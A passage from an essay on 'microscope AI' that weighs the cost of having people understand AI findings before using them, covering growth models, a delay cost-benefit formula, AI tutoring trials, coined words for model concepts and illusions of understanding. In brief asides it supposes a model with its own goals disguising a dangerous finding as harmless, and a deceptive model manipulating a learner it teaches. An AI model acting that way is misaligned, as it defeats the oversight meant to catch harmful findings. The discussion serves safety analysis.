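But it is a strong assumption that unchecked work is worth nothing. People often use translations and weather forecasts without checking them, and they are usually good enough. Catalini and colleagues build the assumption into their model rather than measuring the value of unchecked work. They also count checking as machine work once a machine can do it reliably, so the human limit mostly disappears for formal proofs. Microscope AI would lose the most in areas like this, where machines can both do the work and check it.

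### Growth at the speed of the slowest task

Some economists have built the same kind of bottleneck into models of whole economies. William Baumol described in 1967 how industries that become much more productive tend to shrink as a share of the economy, as farming has done, while industries that improve slowly take up more of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) combines this pattern with automation and suggests that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than on what people and machines do well. One result, as IESE Insight explains, is that workers can keep a constant share of income even as automation continues, because some essential tasks still need them.

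Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of this type to American data. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. At three points a year, machines' advantage doubles about every 23 years. Automation has therefore helped mainly by giving tasks to machines, which improve quickly. A human step works against this by keeping part of the work with people, who improve slowly.

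*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) argues that the large gains arrive only when machines have taken over the vast majority of these slow tasks. Amdahl's law shows why. If a process has ten stages of equal length, making five instant only doubles its speed, while making nine instant speeds it up tenfold. Making the last stage instant as well removes the limit.

Economists disagree about how soon that might happen. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) says Jones and Tonetti's paper suggests that output will be 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but argues for at least 30%, because machines may take over the remaining tasks earlier than they assume.

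That dispute is about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks. Under microscope AI, people would keep the human step even after it stopped being technically necessary. The growth models therefore suggest that the policy would sacrifice little value while people still have to do many other tasks, but a great deal once they no longer have to.

### What understanding adds

The estimates so far count the time people take to understand a finding only as a delay. But people who understand a finding may catch errors, apply it to new problems and avoid harm.

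*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that theories people can follow help scientists find mistakes, think of new hypotheses by analogy and connect different fields. Heidari and Mohseni add that a community needs understanding to anticipate and correct failures in the systems it relies on. An AI that has been more accurate than people so far might not stay accurate in a new area, so somebody who understands the subject has to check its work until there is an independent way to confirm that it will.

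The measurements are less encouraging than these arguments. Explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, and nobody has shown how many errors people would catch if they learned a concept properly first.

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) gives the example of an AI that discovers the best material yet for storing energy. The material could revolutionise batteries, but chemists would understand the discovery only if they could transfer its underlying principles to other situations. A chemist who knew why the material worked might use the same idea to design a better catalyst.

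But if the model is still available, she could ask it for a catalyst. Transfer adds value only when people solve a problem they wouldn't have solved just as well by asking the model. That could happen because the model is unreliable on the new problem, is no longer available, or because nobody thought of the problem until they understood the first answer.

People who come to understand one finding can also help check later ones. Catalini and colleagues worry that if AI takes over the routine work that junior staff learn from, fewer people will have the experience to verify anything. An expert who spends three months learning one concept may check the next ten faster, so some of that time is an investment rather than a loss.

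Finally, people can sometimes use a finding first and understand it later. Heidari and Mohseni point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for over a century without fully knowing how it works, and still use lithium that way. They propose that scientists record such findings as verified but not yet understood, and give priority to explaining them. Patients would then get a treatment as soon as trials showed it worked. This removes the delay, but also the protection that understanding might have given in the meantime, so it isn't microscope AI in the strict sense.

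### When waiting is worth it

The costs and benefits can go into one comparison. Let *V* be the value of a finding if people use it straight away, and let *X* be the expected harm, which is the chance of a serious failure multiplied by its cost. Suppose understanding prevents a share *c* of that harm, and transfer to other problems adds a share *g* to the value. Then:

using it now = *V* − *X*

understanding it first = e^(−*rL*) × [(1 + *g*)*V* − (1 − *c*)*X*]

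Here is what it would take for the two to be equal at a discount rate of 5%, with benefits that last forever:

| Delay | Expected harm needed, if understanding prevents half of it and there is no transfer | Extra value from transfer needed, if there is no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% of the finding's value | 2.5% |
| 2 years | 17% | 11% |
| 10 years | 56% | 65% |
| 17 years | 73% | 134% |

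Suppose a finding has a 1% chance of causing damage worth 20 times its benefit. The expected harm is 20% of the finding's value, so it would be worth waiting two years, but not ten, to understand it. If the wait were six months, even a modest amount of transfer would justify it, even if there were no harm to avoid.

*X* is harder to estimate. Understanding a weather model adds little protection, because people soon notice if its forecasts get worse and can stop using it. Understanding matters much more when failures are rare, take years to appear and can't be undone, but people also have the least data on those failures. A company and its safety critics could put very different numbers into the same formula, and neither could prove the other wrong.

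The expected harm also varies between findings, so people could use most of them straight away and study only the dangerous ones first. Suppose a model produces 10,000 findings worth £1 million each. Of these, 400 have a 5% chance of causing £1 billion of damage, and the rest are harmless. Using everything straight away would bring £10 billion in benefits and £20 billion in expected damage. If people spent two years understanding the 400 dangerous findings well enough to prevent all the damage, and then used only those, they would gain about £360 million. Also using the other 9,600 straight away would bring the total gain to nearly £10 billion.

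If understanding prevented only half the damage, people would do better to leave the 400 dangerous findings unused. Either way, they need to know which findings are dangerous, and a model with its own goals might make a dangerous one look harmless.

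## Can people be helped to learn faster?

The less time people need to understand a finding, the less they lose by waiting. Researchers have proposed using models to teach people, inventing words for concepts that models have learned, and connecting brains directly to computers. Better organisation could also help, since not everybody has to learn every concept. Researchers have properly tested few of these ideas with people, and most of the tests covered material that people already knew how to teach.

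### A model that teaches its own concepts

The specialists Thurston described could explain a proof to each other in minutes, partly because the listener could interrupt. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes having this kind of conversation with an AI model. In agentic interpretability, the model tracks what the learner knows and what confuses her, and offers help without waiting for her to ask the right question.

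Their example is an imaginary version of AlphaZero that can talk. It notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, so it designs puzzles that she can solve with some help but not alone. Through the puzzles and her questions, it gradually teaches her a chess concept that no person has.

To test whether a chess player has learned a concept, researchers show her new positions and ask whether the concept applies. Her score is how often her answer matches *f*(*x*, *y*), the correct answer according to the model, where *x* is the position and *y* is the model's output. When nobody can compute *f*, researchers have to use a practical result instead, such as whether her chess rating rises.

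One difficulty is that models often can't accurately explain why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers, who speak their language fluently but struggle to teach its grammar. Researchers could check the model's explanations to the learner by changing its internals during the conversation and asking it what changed.

The method also needs a cooperative model, and Kim and colleagues accept that it may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives people. This is a serious problem for microscope AI, which was meant to keep the model from acting at all, because a model acts on its student when it studies her and decides what to tell her. It might be safer to have a weaker, trusted model teach concepts that researchers have extracted from the stronger one, though the weaker model would have to understand them first.

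### What AI tutors have achieved

Kim and colleagues' paper is a proposal and reports no trial with learners. Researchers have run trials of AI tutors in ordinary subjects, where students learned from the tutors' outputs.

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, tested an AI tutor with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student learned one of two topics, surface tension or fluid flow, from the tutor and the other in a class where students worked on problems together and got feedback. The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, reports that students learned significantly more from the tutor, and in less time.

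Human teachers had prepared much of the AI tutor's teaching. According to the broadcaster KQED, Kestin gave the tutor the same feedback notes he planned to use in class, and told it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. Nobody has such notes for a concept that only a model has. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) adds that the trial showed an advantage in using the tutor to introduce difficult material, which would leave more class time for advanced problem-solving.

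A trial at a Turkish high school was much less encouraging. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly 1,000 students. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their books and notes.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a test taken without it. Students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI, but did no better on the test. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, conclude that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

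The two trials are compatible, because the Harvard tutor introduced new material while the Turkish students used their tutor for practice. The Turkish trial still shows that people's performance with a model's help is a poor guide to what they have learned. An expert who can apply a new concept only when a model prompts her hasn't learned it.

AI tutors might do more to increase how many people can learn at once than how fast each person learns. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies of surgical skills, with 268 participants. People taught by AI tutors scored 0.20 points higher on an expert rating scale than people taught by human instructors, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.39. The evidence is weak, and the AI groups also reported more mental effort of a kind that doesn't help learning. But a tutor that only matches a human expert would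 still be very useful where experts are scarce, because it could teach people in 100 laboratories at once.

More capable models won't necessarily teach better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another review that combines earlier studies, found no significant difference between models, even though GPT-4 reasons better than GPT-3.5. It suggests this is because the teaching tasks rarely needed the extra ability. The extra ability might matter if the task were to explain something no person understood.

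### Short rules help and long ones can hurt

Another line of research comes closer to microscope AI, because people learn rules that a machine discovered. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that in 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie distinguished between machines that learn, machines that can also state what they have learned, and machines whose statements measurably improve people's performance. He called this last ability ultra-strong machine learning. Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2018. In their study, people who couldn't reliably work out a concept from examples could apply a definition that a program had learned.

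The programs in this research output their rules in formal logic, so nobody has to interpret the internals of a neural network. The experiments are therefore a good test of how well people absorb knowledge, separate from the difficulty of extracting it.

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Their program had learned rules based on "pairs", meaning two of a player's marks in a line with the third square empty. The rule for setting up a win on the next turn is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none, because your opponent can block only one. A player who didn't know this rule might have to imagine each of the opponent's four possible replies and three moves after each, or 12 continuations in all.

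The researchers predicted that a rule would help only if it was short enough to learn and simple enough to apply in one's head. In their experiments, people who received such rules did significantly better than people who learned without help, and people who received rules that were too complex did significantly worse.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether language models could write the explanations. People were taught to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that best divides the possible locations. With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives only 0.54 bits. People then had to use the same strategy to find blockages in water pipes and to search an ordered list.

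Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read explanations by language models and 42 read short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any task. Among the 56 people who had started well, those who read the experts' explanations did much better on circuits than those in either of the other groups. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

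Three language models had also rated the quality of the explanations. They rated those written by language models higher than the hand-written kind that had taught people successfully in earlier studies, including the one on noughts and crosses. The language models' explanations were well organised but wordy, and the raters didn't mark them down for wordiness. The experiment used models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may write better explanations. But a laboratory that used one model to grade another's explanations could make them worse for people without noticing.

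Teachers can also save time by describing a new concept in terms of one that people already have. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) showed people simplified explanations of a model's outputs, such as how much age or weight adds to someone's predicted risk of diabetes. They then introduced predictions for heart disease. Some people saw only how the explanation differed from the one for diabetes, for example that age mattered 1.6 times as much while weight for height mattered about the same.

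The experiment had 400 participants and took a median of 71 minutes. People who saw the changes predicted the second set of results more accurately than people who saw a separate explanation, although the changes took more mental effort to follow. This method can't help much when a model's concept resembles nothing that people know.

### Words for what only machines know

People usually name things they need to talk about often. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin words for machine concepts too. They accept that a long description might do instead, but without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat".

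A new word can also prevent a mistake by reminding people that they still have something to learn about what it names. Researchers at OpenAI once found a neuron that responded to whether text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. That familiar name suggests the neuron represents what people mean by sentiment, but what it represents may differ in ways nobody has checked.

Hewitt and colleagues also added new words to a language model called Gemma. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they trained only the numbers for the new words. They trained one word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly or poorly, so the word came to mean roughly "good by Gemma's ratings". When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for answers that were extremely "not good". Someone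 reading these answers might learn that Gemma rates effusive writing highly.

Models can sometimes explain such words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery or short answers, and asked Gemma to describe them. They then replaced each word with its description to see whether Gemma still behaved the same way. On average, the words moved Gemma's behaviour 92% of the way to the target, compared with 83% for the long descriptions and 39% for the best single-word synonyms.

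Some of the synonyms made no sense to people. Gemma's synonym for a word that meant "in a single sentence" was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another model, Gemini, from 37 sentences to four. An explanation can therefore pass a test on two different models without teaching a person anything.

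Neither paper tested whether people learn faster with new words. A name probably saves time mainly after someone has learned the concept, because it lets them recall and discuss it quickly. Pathologists who know what SARIFA looks like can refer to it in one word, but a beginner still has to look at the slides to learn it.

### Letting a few people learn for everyone

The simplest way to save learning time is to teach fewer concepts. Schut and colleagues' teachability filter removed most of their chess concepts before any grandmaster saw them, but it used another version of AlphaZero as the student. The experiments with "lack" and with noughts and crosses suggest also testing concepts on people.

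Suppose only 20 of 100 concepts are teachable. If ten experts spend 20 hours on each concept, they will waste 16,000 hours on the other 80. Testing every concept first on five volunteers for two hours each would take 1,000 hours and could catch many of the unteachable ones. The volunteers would need enough background to follow the explanations, so they might be expensive to recruit. A strict filter would also tend to reject the strangest concepts, which may include the ones people most want from a superhuman model.

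Specialisation saves even more time. Suppose a specialist needs 500 hours to learn a concept and write a guide, and the guide lets 1,000 doctors learn it in five hours each. The total is 5,500 hours, compared with 500,000 if every doctor learned it without the guide. Biederman and Shiffrar's one-page sheet on chick sexing worked like this. A guide doesn't shorten the specialist's 500 hours, though, so the first doctor still waits about three months. Collins's laser builders also show that a written guide can leave out details the specialist doesn't know are important.

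Specialists can go further and turn a concept into a checklist or an instrument that most people use without learning the concept. For example, a hospital could use the score from the software that measures the tumour adipose feature like a blood test result. This is still direct use for the doctor, but unlike with the original model, specialists know what the software is supposed to measure, so they could check whether it still recognised fat cells if a laboratory changed how it stained its slides.

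This arrangement keeps some of the protection of microscope AI with a fraction of the effort. But everyone depends on a few specialists, who could all share the same mistake or retire without training successors. Two teams that learned the concept separately could check each other, though this would take twice as much specialist time.

### A faster connection to the brain

Elon Musk's company Neuralink implants electrodes in the brain, and he hopes such devices will let people exchange information with computers much faster than they can by typing or talking. The devices can clearly help someone who is too paralysed to use a keyboard.

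Zheng and Meister doubt that an implant would speed up anyone else, because they think the limit of roughly 10 bits per second lies in the brain rather than in the eyes or fingers. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about that rate, and suggest he could use a telephone instead.

Even a perfect connection might not help much with a difficult concept. If someone needs 20 hours to learn to use an idea and spends only 42 minutes of that reading the explanation, receiving the pages instantly would save her less than 4% of the time.

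An implant would save much more time if it could write the finished skill straight into her memory. But engineers would have to understand how her brain stores that skill as well as how the model does, and her brain would be much harder to experiment on than the model.

### Feeling that you understand

Any method that makes learning feel easier could also make people think they understand something when they don't. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write a detailed explanation of how each device worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that people misjudged their knowledge of facts and procedures much less.

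Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could create similar illusions among scientists. A scientist who relies on a model may mistake its ability to predict for her own understanding. She may also believe she is considering every possible hypothesis when she is considering only those AI tools can test. Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists could produce more but understand less.

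Explanations of a model can be convincing even when they contain no information about what it learned. Some methods highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly affected a neural network's output. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and others, which found that people couldn't tell the highlights for a trained network from those for an untrained one. An untrained network hasn't learned anything, so anyone who felt the highlights helped them understand it would be wrong.

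Asking people to write out an explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil did, is an easy way to expose overconfidence. Testing them on new cases without the model's help is better, because someone can write a fluent explanation and still be unable to use it.

A test of whether someone has learned a new concept should also include plenty of cases where that concept and the nearest familiar one give different answers. Suppose a feature in a model responds to lumps with blurred edges, but a radiologist thinks it responds to large lumps. If the two descriptions agree on 90% of scans, she will score about 90% on an ordinary test and seem to have learned the concept. On a test where they disagree about half the scans, she will score about 50%.

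Researchers could also give a second group a plausible but false explanation. If that group scores just as well, the real explanation probably taught people nothing, however confident they feel. For a concept that takes 20 hours to learn, a test of 60 scans at one minute each would add only an hour.
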